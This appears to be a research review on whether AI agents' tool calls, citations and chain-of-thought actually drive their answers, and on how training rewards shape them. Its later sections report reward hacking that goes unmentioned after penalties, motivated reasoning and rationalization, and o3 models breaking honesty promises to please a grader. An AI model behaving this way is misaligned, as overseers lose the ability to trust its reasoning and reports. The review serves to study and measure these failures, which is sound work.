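On V*, only 57% of DeepEyes' correct answers and 43% of Pixel Reasoner's came with a crop of the queried object. On the largest images, the figure for DeepEyes was about 10%. Thyme scored low mainly because it called a tool in fewer than 10% of its attempts. It often reasoned as if it had a crop it had never made. CodeV, which Hou and colleagues trained, did best, but its training rewarded crops that contain the queried object, so this test is close to its training target (see "Rewarding steps for being used").

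A crop can show the right object and still have no effect on the answer. When Hou and colleagues corrupted or removed every crop on V*, DeepEyes changed its answer in about 5% of cases, Pixel Reasoner in 1% to 4%, and CodeV in 8% to 10%. CodeV's reasoning changed in 79% to 90% of cases, compared with 3% to 6% for DeepEyes, but it usually reached the same answer some other way, so its crops were also mostly unnecessary on these questions.

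### Replacing every crop

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, audited six models on five benchmarks. First, they ran each model with and without the crop tool, using the same weights. Then they ran it with the tool again, but answered every request for a crop with a random piece of the same image. These are the accuracies on V*, in percent:

| Model | No tool | Real crops | Random crops | Random crops, answer forced at the call limit |
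|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.8 | not tested |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2 | 84.8 | 82.7 | not tested |
| Thyme | 80.2 | 83.2 | 82.2 | not tested |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0 | 86.4 | 38.2 | 69.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2 | 91.1 | 30.4 | 73.0 |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3 | 87.8 | 23.6 | 36.6 |

DeepEyes made about one call per question and performed no worse without the real crops. When asked what a glove was made of, it wrote that rubber is a common material for food-handling gloves and that it would zoom in to confirm. Wang and colleagues returned random noise instead of the crop. DeepEyes then wrote that the glove was "indeed" flexible, described its smooth texture, and answered rubber. The call served the same purpose as the museum agent's note N, which was written without a lookup.

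Thyme's stable accuracy is weaker evidence, because the model averaged only 0.1 calls per question, which left little to replace. Pixel Reasoner lost 2.1 points on V* but 15.1 on MME-RealWorld-Lite, so whether a model uses its crops can depend on the task.

Part of Mini-o3's 64.2-point drop, which makes it look like the opposite of DeepEyes, comes from runs that never produced an answer. Mini-o3 often detected that a random crop didn't match its request and tried again, and its average number of calls rose from 2.1 to 9.1. About 85% of its runs reached the limit of 12 calls, and a run that ended there without an answer counted as wrong. When Wang and colleagues forced an answer at the limit, accuracy rose only from 23.6% to 36.6%. Missing answers therefore account for 13.0 points of the drop, leaving 51.2. For the two Qwen models, forcing an answer recovered about two thirds of the drop.

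Mini-o3 gets 82.3% right on V* without the tool, so real crops add only 5.5 points. Most of the remaining 51.2-point drop must therefore come from irrelevant crops misleading the model, as the corrupted note did in the museum example, rather than from losing the real ones. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that reactions to the bad crops may contribute to this drop. Qwen3-VL-8B's results support this, since it scored 61.8% with black images, about twice its score with random crops. In one example, it treated the black image as a technical fault and answered from the original picture.

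Real crops help more on harder tasks. On VisualProbe, which includes difficult visual searches, the tool raised Mini-o3's accuracy from 33.7% to 55.0%. DeepEyes gained nothing on VisualProbe or the other four benchmarks.

### What a single crop adds

Wang and colleagues also measured individual calls on V*, where the questions are multiple choice. Just before a call, they inserted the marker that opens an answer and read the model's probability for each option. From these they calculated the right option's lead, which is its probability minus that of the most probable wrong option. They measured the lead again after the call, once with the real crop and once with a random crop.

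The average DeepEyes call raised the lead by 0.412 with the real crop and by 0.359 with a random crop. About 87% of the call's apparent contribution therefore did not depend on what the crop showed. That share was 45% for Mini-o3 (0.051 of 0.113) and almost zero for Qwen3-VL-8B (0.001 of 0.200).

An irrelevant crop may help because of when the measurement takes place. DeepEyes nearly always makes one call and then answers, so asking it for an answer before the call interrupts it at an unusual point, when its preference may be less settled. The likelihood scores discussed earlier have a similar problem if the trainer measures the answer's probability before the agent has finished reasoning.

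This matters for any method that rewards a turn for raising the probability of the right answer, as IGPO does. DeepEyes is equally accurate with and without the tool, so the advantage of calling it is about 0 on average. If a trainer used the rise in the lead as credit, nearly all of the 0.412 would be credit error. With a learning rate of 1, the share of trajectories with tool calls would rise from 10% to 90% in about 65 updates. Subtracting the gain from a random crop, much as Liang and colleagues do with random documents, leaves 0.053. This would slow the same rise to about 500 updates but wouldn't prevent it.

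Writing the call might also help by itself, because the model has to state where to look and what to look for. Shao, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels*. They trained one model on examples with real crops and another on the same examples with each crop replaced by a text notice that the image had been skipped. The second model received no crops in training or testing, but averaged 71.2% on six benchmarks, compared with 69.8% for the first.

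A call whose result goes unused can still be useful if the text of the call helps the model answer. In a smaller experiment, removing the reasoning before each call lowered average accuracy on three benchmarks from 73.1% to 61.8%, and removing the crop coordinates lowered it to 66.3%. But the original model, answering directly with no tool and no extra training, averaged 73.9% on the six benchmarks, higher than either trained version. Shao and colleagues therefore show that these crops were unnecessary, but not that writing a call is better than making no call.

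### How many calls matter

Wang and colleagues sorted the runs of four models on V* into groups. In the group they call "Calling Without Looking", either the model strongly favoured the right answer before its first call, or no real crop helped noticeably more than a random one. This group contained 73% of DeepEyes' runs, 71% of Qwen3-VL-8B's, 59% of Qwen3-VL-4B's and 35% of Mini-o3's. For three of the models, most of the tool's benefit came from another group, "Calibrated", in which a crop helped and the model stopped in time.

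That last result follows partly from the definitions, because a run counts as calibrated only if a crop raised the right answer's lead. The timing of the final answer is more informative. The model had written its final answer before the call in about 58% of the runs that called without looking, compared with about 28% of calibrated runs.

In *ToolGate*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) studied a different kind of agent, a general model (Qwen3-VL-30B) prompted to alternate between reasoning and using tools. It had six tools, including text recognition and object detection. They made the model choose an answer before and after each of 15,782 calls. The choice changed from wrong to right after 11.8% of calls and from right to wrong after 9.9%. The other 78.3% of calls didn't change whether the answer was right.

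This test can miss delayed benefits. If a question needs two lookups, the first may leave the answer wrong and still be essential. Liu and colleagues therefore also trained a small classifier to block calls that seemed unlikely to help. This reduced the number of calls from 2.73 to 1.02 per question without lowering average accuracy, so most of the calls were unnecessary in practice.

These agents don't ignore tools in general. When Liu and colleagues inserted a false report that a visible object was absent, the model's average probability of saying it could see the object was 0.142, compared with 0.993 when the report was correct.

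Newer models also use crops when a question requires them. *VisualNeedle* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has 300 questions whose answers depend on tiny details, nearly all covering less than 1% of the image. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 56.0% right with real crops and 12.0% when every crop came back black. On V*, the same change lowered its accuracy only from 97.4% to 84.3%. Evidence from V* alone therefore probably understates how much agents rely on their tools, because models can answer most of its questions from the whole image.

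The number of calls an agent makes is also a poor sign of how well it uses them. On VisualNeedle, GPT-5.4 averaged 11.1 crops per question and gained 16.9 points of accuracy from the tool, while Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 3.7 crops and gained 39.7 points.

### Unused searches and citations

The equivalent test for a text search agent is to remove what a search returned and run the agent again from that point. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) does this separately for each of the ten documents returned at every search step. It concludes that static measures of a document's usefulness don't predict its causal effect. Nobody seems to have published a count of unused searches.

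Indirect evidence suggests that such searches are common. Liang and colleagues' agents learned to skip many searches on single-fact questions without losing overall accuracy. One of Meng and colleagues' baseline agents still gave the same answer after they removed the passage that supported it.

Researchers have studied citations more directly. A model may write an answer from memory and then look for a passage that agrees with it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024), by Jonas Wallat and colleagues, calls such a citation post-rationalized. The passage may well support the claim, but the citation is faithful only if the answer causally depends on the passage.

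Khan and Bhuyan (2026) tested this in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, using Wallat and colleagues' method. A model answers a question from five passages and cites one for each sentence of its answer. The researchers then copy four consecutive words from one of those sentences into a passage that the model didn't cite for it, and ask the question again. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After the researchers added four words to the plot summary of an unrelated Batman episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary.

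Citations moved in this way for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. Khan and Bhuyan summarize the Wikipedia results as one unfaithful citation in seven, which is a little high, since the three sets together give about one in eight. The share of citations that move also only approximates the share that are unfaithful. A citation could be an afterthought even if it doesn't move. A move may also only show that the model follows instructions, because the altered passage now contains the claim's wording. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this last possibility but haven't checked how often it occurs.

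They ran the same test on three search agents that other researchers had trained from this model by reinforcement learning. The training rewarded correct answers and, for one agent, search steps, but never checked citations. Two of the agents showed no detectable difference from the original model. The third, R-Search, had a higher rate on all four sets, but only one difference (3.0 points) was statistically significant. This fits the earlier analysis of uniform credit. But Khan and Bhuyan supplied the passages and switched off the agents' own searches, so the agents might cite differently in normal use.

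### Why agents make calls they do not need

A bonus for calling tools is an obvious possible cause of unused calls. Hou and colleagues write that developers of visual agents typically reward a correct answer and add a bonus for calling a tool. They cite DeepEyes as a model whose reward doesn't depend on how it uses the tool.

Suppose the agent gets a bonus of 0.1 for making at least one tool call in an episode that ends with a right answer. If the call doesn't change the chance of success, its expected bonus is 0.1 times that chance, and all of it is credit error. The error is 0.095 on an easy question that the agent gets right 95% of the time, but only 0.02 on a hard one that it gets right 20% of the time. The bonus therefore encourages useless calls most on easy questions, where the agent needs the least help. One call is enough to get the bonus, which is consistent with DeepEyes never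 making a second round of calls on V*.

When Hou and colleagues trained a model without starting from supervised examples, it exploited the tool reward when the reward was easy to earn and avoided writing code altogether once they added penalties.

Wang and colleagues hypothesize that the cause is instead training that rewards only the outcome. An agent that uses its crop and an agent that ignores it get the same reward for a right answer, so training doesn't favor the one that uses it. This could explain why useless calls persist, but not why they would spread, because their average credit under an outcome reward is 0. If DeepEyes received a bonus for calls, it also isn't an example of outcome-only training.

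Some experiments even suggest the opposite. When Hou and colleagues rewarded only accuracy, their model drifted towards reasoning in text without tools. They had found that, before supervised training, models were right less often when they used code than when they answered directly. If calling a tool makes a correct answer less likely, an outcome reward should make such calls rarer. In reinforcement learning experiments by Shao and colleagues, the model that received real crops had stopped calling the tool by update 300. Oddly, the model that never received a crop kept calling it in about 75% of cases. Shao and colleagues trained each version only once, so the difference may be partly due to chance.

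Outcome training can also improve an agent's answers without making its calls more useful. In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested two models at 21 points during training, with and without a crop tool. Most of the improvement also appeared without the tool. The models learned to make fewer mistakes when the tool was available, but got little better at using it to correct answers they would otherwise have got wrong.

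Supervised examples are a third possible cause. Shao and colleagues took 1,000 training examples for DeepEyes V2, a successor to DeepEyes, and asked Gemini 3 Flash the same questions. It got 51.2% right with the question alone and 73.5% when it also had the image. When they replaced the image with the reasoning and crop instructions that the example contained before any crop came back, it got 73.1%. The text before the crop was therefore about as informative as the image. A model that imitates such examples could learn to crop after it has largely worked out the answer.

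Reinforcement learning that gives these calls an average credit of 0 would then leave the habit in place. This may partly explain the behavior of Qwen3-VL-8B, whose developers trained it to use a crop tool through supervised examples and reinforcement learning. In 64% of its calls on V*, the right answer already had a lead of more than 0.95.

For DeepEyes, the bonus seems the most likely cause, because it explains both why the model calls the tool and why it stops after one call. No experiment has yet isolated its effect. Wang and colleagues say that testing their own hypothesis would require matched training runs that differ only in the reward, and the same runs could test the bonus.

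## Reasoning written after the answer is settled

A visual agent that has already written its answer and then zooms in to confirm it has made a decorative tool call. A language model can do the same with words alone, by settling on an answer and then writing reasoning that seems to lead to it. Suppose the museum agent skips the lookup, remembers a town, and writes five sentences about the founder's family before naming that town. Researchers often call such reasoning "unfaithful", but that word covers three different problems, each with its own test:

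- Settled answer: the agent would have named the same town without the five sentences. A researcher can remove the reasoning or cut it short and see whether the answer changes.
- Omitted cause: something that the reasoning doesn't mention decided the answer, such as the way the question was worded. A researcher can change the suspected cause, keep everything else the same, and see whether the answer changes while the reasoning stays silent about it.
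- Motivated reasoning: training favoured a conclusion, and the reasoning plays up the case for it and plays down the case against. A researcher can train models towards opposite conclusions and see whether each one argues for its own.

These problems can occur separately. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, point out that motivated reasoning may accurately record how a model reached its conclusion. The answer may then depend on the reasoning, so a test that removes the reasoning would not detect a problem.

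### Predicting the answer before the reasoning starts

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked inside models for answers that were settled before the reasoning began. They gave four sets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible, to five models with up to 9 billion parameters. At the last token before the reasoning, they recorded the model's activations, the numbers that a network computes as it processes text. They averaged the activations separately for questions that the model went on to answer yes and those it went on to answer no, then subtracted one average from the other to get a direction. A new question is scored by how closely its activations align with that direction.

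Given one question that the model will answer yes and one that it will answer no, the score ranks the two correctly about 99% of the time or more on two of the four sets. It does so 81% to 96% of the time on the sports questions, depending on the model, and 69% to 88% of the time on logical deduction.

Cox and colleagues then added this direction to the activations while the model was writing, to push it towards the opposite answer. The answer often flipped, and the reasoning changed to fit. In one case, the model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player to support its new answer. In other cases, the premises were true but the conclusion didn't follow from them. Adding an unrelated direction at the same strength flipped fewer answers, although at high strengths the flip rate approached 50%, which is what guessing would produce.

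The steering continued throughout the reasoning, so these flips show that the direction influences the answer, but not that the answer was settled beforehand. Steering also rarely flipped the answers of a model trained to reason, whichever direction Cox and colleagues used. They got better evidence about timing from a simpler test, in which they replaced the reasoning with three dots. The answer changed at most 20% of the time in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set.

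But a mistake in the reasoning can still overturn a settled answer. When Cox and colleagues inserted one that implied the opposite answer, every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms, even though reasoning adds little accuracy on those questions. So reasoning may mislead an agent that doesn't need it. After the museum agent's lookup, for example, a note naming the wrong town does harm even though a true note doesn't help.

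A model's confidence in its first answer also affects the reasoning it writes. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured confidence from the probabilities that models gave to each option when answering directly. On commonsense questions where a 7-billion-parameter model was confident, it wrote shorter reasoning, devoted more of it to explaining the chosen option and less to rejecting the others, and more often supported its original answer. Easy questions need less reasoning, which could explain some of this but not all of it, because the model also tended to stick to its answer when it was confidently wrong.

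None of this tells us what training does to reasoning, because neither team trained the models it studied.

### Causal importance and sufficiency

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) measured reasoning before and after reinforcement learning. A program set the reward by scoring only the final answer, from 0 to 1.

Their first measure is the causal importance of reasoning, or CIR. The researcher cuts the reasoning off after k tokens, forces the model to answer, and records the probability pₖ of the answer it originally gave. With T tokens in total, p_T is the probability after the full reasoning, and

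CIR = (1/T) · Σ JS(pₖ, p_T)

where the sum runs over every cut-off point. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two probabilities are equal. With base-2 logarithms it reaches 1 when one of them is 0 and the other is 1. If the model is as sure of its answer at the start as at the end, CIR is 0.

A CIR near 0.1 means that the answer depended little on most of the text, but not necessarily that the model had decided before it wrote anything. If the museum agent's probability of its answer rises from 0.4 to 0.9 halfway through the reasoning, the divergence between these probabilities is 0.21. It applies to half the tokens, so CIR is only 0.11. If the first tenth of the reasoning instead raises the probability from 0.1 to 1 and the agent spends the rest elaborating, CIR is 0.08, even though the agent needed that first tenth.

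The second measure, the sufficiency of reasoning (SR), tests whether another reader could follow the reasoning to an answer. A program deletes the answer wherever it appears in the reasoning. A second language model then answers twice, once from the question and the remaining reasoning, and once from the remaining reasoning alone. SR is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. This works for puzzles that the model has to work out, but it would work badly for the museum question, because even an honest report of the lookup would no longer identify the town once the program had deleted the birthplace.

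Reasoning can have high sufficiency but low causal importance, as when a model writes a clear proof of something it already knew. The reverse is true of vague notes that the model relies on.

### What outcome rewards did to both

The main experiments used a 3-billion-parameter model and 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles that a program can check. Yu and colleagues chose tasks where the model had some initial success but room to improve. During training, causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. By the end, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks.

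So outcome rewards didn't push the reasoning consistently in either direction, which is roughly what we'd expect, since those rewards aren't based on the reasoning. Tasks with higher causal importance before training tended to have higher causal importance afterwards too (a rank correlation of 0.40), and the tendency was stronger for sufficiency (0.62).

Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. Sufficiency fell on 63% of the tasks where accuracy improved by less. On one of these, which requires applying a list of operations to a grid of numbers, the model became more accurate, but its reasoning shrank to a general plan or a partial restatement of the instructions, with none of the intermediate grids.

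To test whether the model was working out the answer outside its written reasoning, Yu and colleagues trained more copies to answer immediately after the question, keeping all other settings the same. On tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, the copies that reasoned were on average 5.3 points less accurate than the copies that didn't, but on the other tasks they were 18 points more accurate.

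This comparison is stronger evidence than CIR because it doesn't depend on interrupting a model at a point where it would never normally answer. On the low-scoring tasks, the reasoning as a whole had stopped contributing to the answer. This can happen even when credit is assigned correctly. Suppose that reasoning initially raises the chance of solving a puzzle from 0.4 to 0.9, and that training gradually teaches the model to solve it directly. Once the chance is 0.9 with or without reasoning, the advantage of reasoning is 0, and an outcome reward neither encourages nor discourages it.

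### Teaching the model to use its reasoning

The decline may also happen because the model never finds reasoning that would help. To test this, Yu and colleagues took eight tasks with CIR and SR close to 0 and first trained the model on worked reasoning by a stronger model, o3-mini. The examples left out the final answers. Ordinary reinforcement learning on outcomes followed. The approximate results at the end were:

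| Worked examples | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without examples and reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets of examples, so reasoning can help on these tasks. Without examples, the model learned a mediocre shortcut instead of the better method. Some of the gain may come from the examples teaching the model how to solve the puzzles rather than from greater reliance on reasoning. But when training started with the examples, the same outcome reward raised both measures instead of lowering them.

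Yu and colleagues also tried adding either the SR or the CIR of the whole reasoning to the outcome reward, giving it as much weight as a right answer. To save computation, they calculated CIR at only about ten cut-off points. Rewarding one measure generally also raised the other, and accuracy stayed about the same as with the outcome reward alone.

A model could raise its SR by copying the question into its reasoning, because the second language model would then see the question both times. Yu and colleagues therefore checked the results with a stricter version that also removes paraphrases of the question, and still found an improvement. ("Rewarding steps for being used" covers how a model could game a reward for causal importance.)

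The unchanged accuracy is a little disappointing. The worked examples made the reasoning matter more and improved the answers, but the added rewards only made the reasoning matter more. Yu and colleagues explain that these rewards contain no information about how to solve the task, so they can't help much where the model hardly ever succeeds.

### Hard tasks that need the reasoning

Reasoning can help a model reach the right answer, though the benefit varies by task. In experiments by Cox and colleagues, it raised a 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6% on logical deduction, but only from 87.4% to 87.8% on anachronisms. Answers on logical deduction were also the hardest to predict from the activations before the reasoning, so the model seems to work out many of them while it writes.

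Wan and colleagues found a similar contrast between maths and common sense. Reasoning raised the accuracy of their three models by 13, 19 and 28 points on a set of algebra word problems, but changed it by −2, +4 and +14 points on commonsense questions.

*Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) uses three puzzles that a 4-billion-parameter model solves less than 20% of the time without reasoning and more than 90% of the time with it. On such puzzles, the model can't usually have settled on the right answer before it starts reasoning. The researchers chose the puzzles for this gap, so the figures don't show how common such tasks are.

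Liu and colleagues also propose three tests that help to explain why reasoning might fail to matter, or matter in a strange way. Each compares the log-probability of the model's answer before and after a change to the reasoning:

- Necessity: the researcher tells the model not to reason at all. If the answer is about as likely as before, it was probably settled in advance.
- Substantivity: the researcher swaps in reasoning of the same length about an unrelated task. If the answer is still likely, the model may be computing it internally while it writes, whatever the words are.
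- Paraphrasability: the researcher rewords the reasoning. If the answer becomes much less likely, the model may depend on a hidden code in the wording.

Researchers checked the tests on models they had deliberately trained to have each fault. To train a model to reason after its answer was already settled, they put the right answer in the prompt during supervised training and had the model produce the reasoning anyway.

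The scores don't work well as a measure of how much the reasoning helped. If p is the answer's probability with reasoning and q its probability without, necessity is (log p − log q) / −(log p + log q). When reasoning raises the probability from 0.4 to 0.9, necessity is 0.79. When it raises the probability from 0.9 to 0.99, necessity is 0.83, even though the reasoning made much less difference. The tests are better suited to following one model through training and comparing it with its own starting point, which is how Liu and colleagues used them.

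A bigger limitation for step credit is that most of these tests treat the reasoning as one block. If the museum agent works out which of two founders the question means, looks up the birthplace and then adds its note N, removing all of the reasoning will hurt the answer, so the whole block will count as necessary, including the note. Cutting the reasoning off at successive points, as CIR does, at least shows where the answer stops changing, and a researcher could treat anything after that point as possibly decorative.

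### Answers with an unmentioned cause

Some causes of an answer never appear in the reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2026) looked for such causes in 15 models from six developers, using ordinary questions without planted hints. The questions came in 4,834 pairs, each making the same comparison in both directions, such as whether film A came out later than film B and whether film B came out later than film A. The correct answer is yes for exactly one question in each pair.

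One pair of questions was about the Ajay River in India and a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly said no in 99% of its attempts, and in the example that Arcuschin and colleagues print, it argued from the hemispheres the two places are in. Asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it wrongly said no 63% of the time. There it argued that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents.

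A single inconsistent pair could be an accident, so Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair only if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points over ten attempts at each. Its answers to all questions of that type had to lean towards yes or no by at least 5 points. The right answer to the question it did worse on had to go against this lean.

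By this standard, GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13.49% of pairs and Claude 3.5 Haiku on 7.42%. The rates were much lower for models that reason at length, at 0.37% for DeepSeek R1, 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current models.

Arcuschin and colleagues favour the explanation that the model leans towards yes or no for a given type of question and then finds reasons. They admit that the wording might instead affect which facts the model recalls, in which case the reasoning would be wrong but not a rationalization. They could partly predict the lean from the model's activations before the reasoning began, which supports their explanation. Reinforcement learning doesn't seem to be the original source of the unfaithfulness, since a version of Llama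 3.1 with no such training was unfaithful on 3.25% of question pairs, compared with 2.09% for a later version trained to follow instructions.

Researchers found that on hard maths problems, models sometimes reached a correct answer through a plainly illogical step and presented that step as part of a rigorous argument. When shown the same step in a separate conversation, the same model classified it as illogical.

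### A penalty that removed the admission

Training can also teach a model to leave the cause out. Google described a case of reward hacking in its October 2026 safety work on the Gemini 4 Argon model, which is presented in Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) and detailed in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning.

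*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage that describes the run as small and "not part of any production model", so it wasn't Argon's own training. Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a similar run in which the reasoning was no longer visible, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

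The 61% fall also makes the penalty look more effective than it was. If the number of hacks rose by roughly the same 26% as the features that go with them, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 silent and 89 open, there would be 126 at the end, 46 silent and 80 open. Open hacking would have fallen by only about 10%, while silent hacking would have quadrupled.

Penalizing a sentence can produce the opposite error from the museum note. A sentence such as "I'll hard-code the expected output" doesn't make the shortcut work any better, so its advantage is 0. A penalty makes its credit error negative, and training removes the sentence, but the shortcut still earns the reward whenever the checker misses it. A judge that marked down the museum agent for writing "I'm guessing" would teach it to guess without saying so.

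### Arguing for what training rewarded

Howe and Carroll's experiment shows how motivated reasoning can develop. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write its reasoning and then its answer. In one of five settings, training favoured compliance with harmful requests. In the other four, it favoured one side of an everyday choice, either between a safe and a risky option or between a smaller reward now and a larger one later.

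In each of ten rounds, the model produced 16 completions per prompt and received a score for each. Training then made the best-scoring completion more likely and the worst-scoring one less likely. The reward's only other part was a penalty for wrong formatting. Training credited whole completions, so it also reinforced any reasoning that came with a favoured answer.

Afterwards, Howe and Carroll gave the models written principles that contradicted their training. They told a model trained to choose money now, for example, that it should prefer the larger payment later. The models followed such principles less often with each round of training. In their reasoning, they reinterpreted the principles or played down the conflict. In one completion, the model argued that writing a racist essay would benefit society by making people angry and so raising awareness of racism.

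A larger language model rated the reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated), and its ratings rose during training in all five settings. One of the researchers rated 50 examples by hand, and 46 of those ratings were within one point of the larger model's. The ratings rose whether models were trained to prefer safe or risky options, so the increase doesn't depend on one set of principles being harder to follow.

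The contradictory principles weren't in the prompt during training, so no completion was ever rewarded for distorting them. Training taught the model which conclusion to reach and to write reasoning before it. Those two habits were enough to produce rationalizations when the model was given an instruction to the contrary. A step score that is exact for every agent step in training could therefore still leave an agent that rationalizes when given a new instruction.

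The result has two limitations. In the four everyday settings, the model had to say which answer it thought was right before going through the principles, which tends to encourage it to justify that answer. With a more natural prompt, motivated reasoning still usually increased, but less smoothly. The judge was also given the principles, so it may have rated some reasoning as motivated mainly because the model ended up disobeying them.

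### Siding with the grader

The models in that experiment learned to favour particular conclusions. A more capable model might learn, more generally, to favour whatever it believes earns reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking and tests for it at several stages of a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

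A model that wants to please its grader is hard to distinguish from one that wants to do what its developers intend, because the two behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark and colleagues separated them by changing what the model believed. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and articles, in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The documents always set the two preferences against each other because, if only the grader's had changed, a model might have assumed that everyone else shared it.

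Both copies then faced coding tasks that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. A copy from early in the run broke the promise 40% of the time if it believed that the grader rewarded completion, and 24% of the time if it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For a copy from late in the run, the rates were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78. The late model already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, so only the belief that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behaviour much.

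The pattern also appeared in choices with no right answer, such as which quotation marks to use in a program. On average across 14 coding tests, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users and leadership as the run went on. In conflicts that didn't involve the grader, their preferences changed comparatively little.

This isn't always rationalization. These models often wrote in their reasoning that the grader was the reason for their choice, so the reasoning may have been accurate about a motive that the developers didn't want. But in tests designed to bring out such behaviour, two of the o3 models reasoned about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at it in 39% to 42%, so in at least 7% of transcripts they took such actions without reasoning about the grader.

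Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. In the LessWrong post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment with Olmo 3 and didn't find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. This suggests that the details of the training matter, though one failed replication on a different model doesn't overturn the o3 result.

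Meinke (2026), one of the researchers on the o3 study, warns in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* against confusing reward-seeking with reward hacking. A model that seeks reward works out what would score well and acts on it, so it may behave well if it expects the grader to catch cheating. A model can hack its reward without knowing that a reward exists, and the museum agent's note can spread in this way.

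### Which rewards these studies used

| Study | Training in the study | What the reward depended on |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | reinforcement learning | the final answer, plus CIR or SR of the whole reasoning in some runs |
| Howe and Carroll | ten rounds of preference training | the score of a whole completion, minus a penalty for wrong formatting |
| Google's small run | reinforcement learning | included a penalty for shortcuts that also reached the reasoning |
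| Højmark and colleagues | OpenAI's o3 run, at several stages | capabilities, with no safety training |
| Liu and colleagues | supervised examples | no reward |
| Cox and colleagues, Wan and colleagues, Arcuschin and colleagues | none | no reward |

None of these experiments set out to give each step its own credit. Google's run is the closest comparison, because a penalty changed what the model wrote without stopping the behavior. Nie and colleagues did reward each sentence separately, but they didn't test whether the answer was already settled when the model wrote each one. A researcher could test this by training the same model once with uniform credit and once with a judge's score for each step, then comparing how early in the reasoning the answer stops changing.

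## Rewarding steps for being used

Visual agents often crop an image and then give the answer they would have given without the crop. A trainer can try to stop this by rewarding a crop only if it helped, but that requires a way to test for help. One recent method has a judge check whether the crop shows what the question asks about. Another measures how much the crop raises the model's probability of the right answer.

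### Paying for relevant crops

Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *FaithEyes*, train an agent that writes code to crop, rotate or otherwise process an image. The same model, with a different prompt, judges each processed image. The judge gets only the question and the image, without the agent's reasoning or code, and marks the image helpful if it shows what the question asks about. The agent receives the verdict with a short reason, and the system discards unhelpful images. The tool reward for a trajectory with at least one call is

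tool reward = 1 − (failed calls + unhelpful calls) / all calls

This reward has a weight of 0.2, compared with 1 for a right answer, and the agent gets it even if its answer is wrong. When Wang and colleagues gave it only after right answers, the share of tool calls that failed to run rose at times to about 18%, and the agent eventually almost stopped calling tools. They explain that working code no longer got a higher reward than broken code on questions the agent couldn't answer.

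Hiding the agent's reasoning protects the judge from persuasion. The museum agent would gain nothing from its note N, because the judge would never read it. But without the reasoning, the judge can't tell whether the agent already knew the answer. If the museum agent is certain of the birthplace and looks it up anyway, the page is relevant and the lookup earns 0.2. The lookup doesn't change the chance of success, so the whole 0.2 is credit error, and training would make needless lookups more common.

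One ablation changed only the reward, so that the tool reward no longer depended on helpfulness. The agent's crops became much less relevant. The share of correct answers that came with at least one helpful image, as judged by a larger model, fell from 86.7% to 75.5% on V\*, from 76.2% to 40.8% on HR-Bench 4K, and from 53.1% to 9.8% on HR-Bench 8K. Average accuracy on the three sets fell only from 79.4% to 78.1%. So the credit rule strongly affects what the agent crops, but most of the additional relevant crops probably made no difference to the answer.

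### Paying for crops that were needed and used

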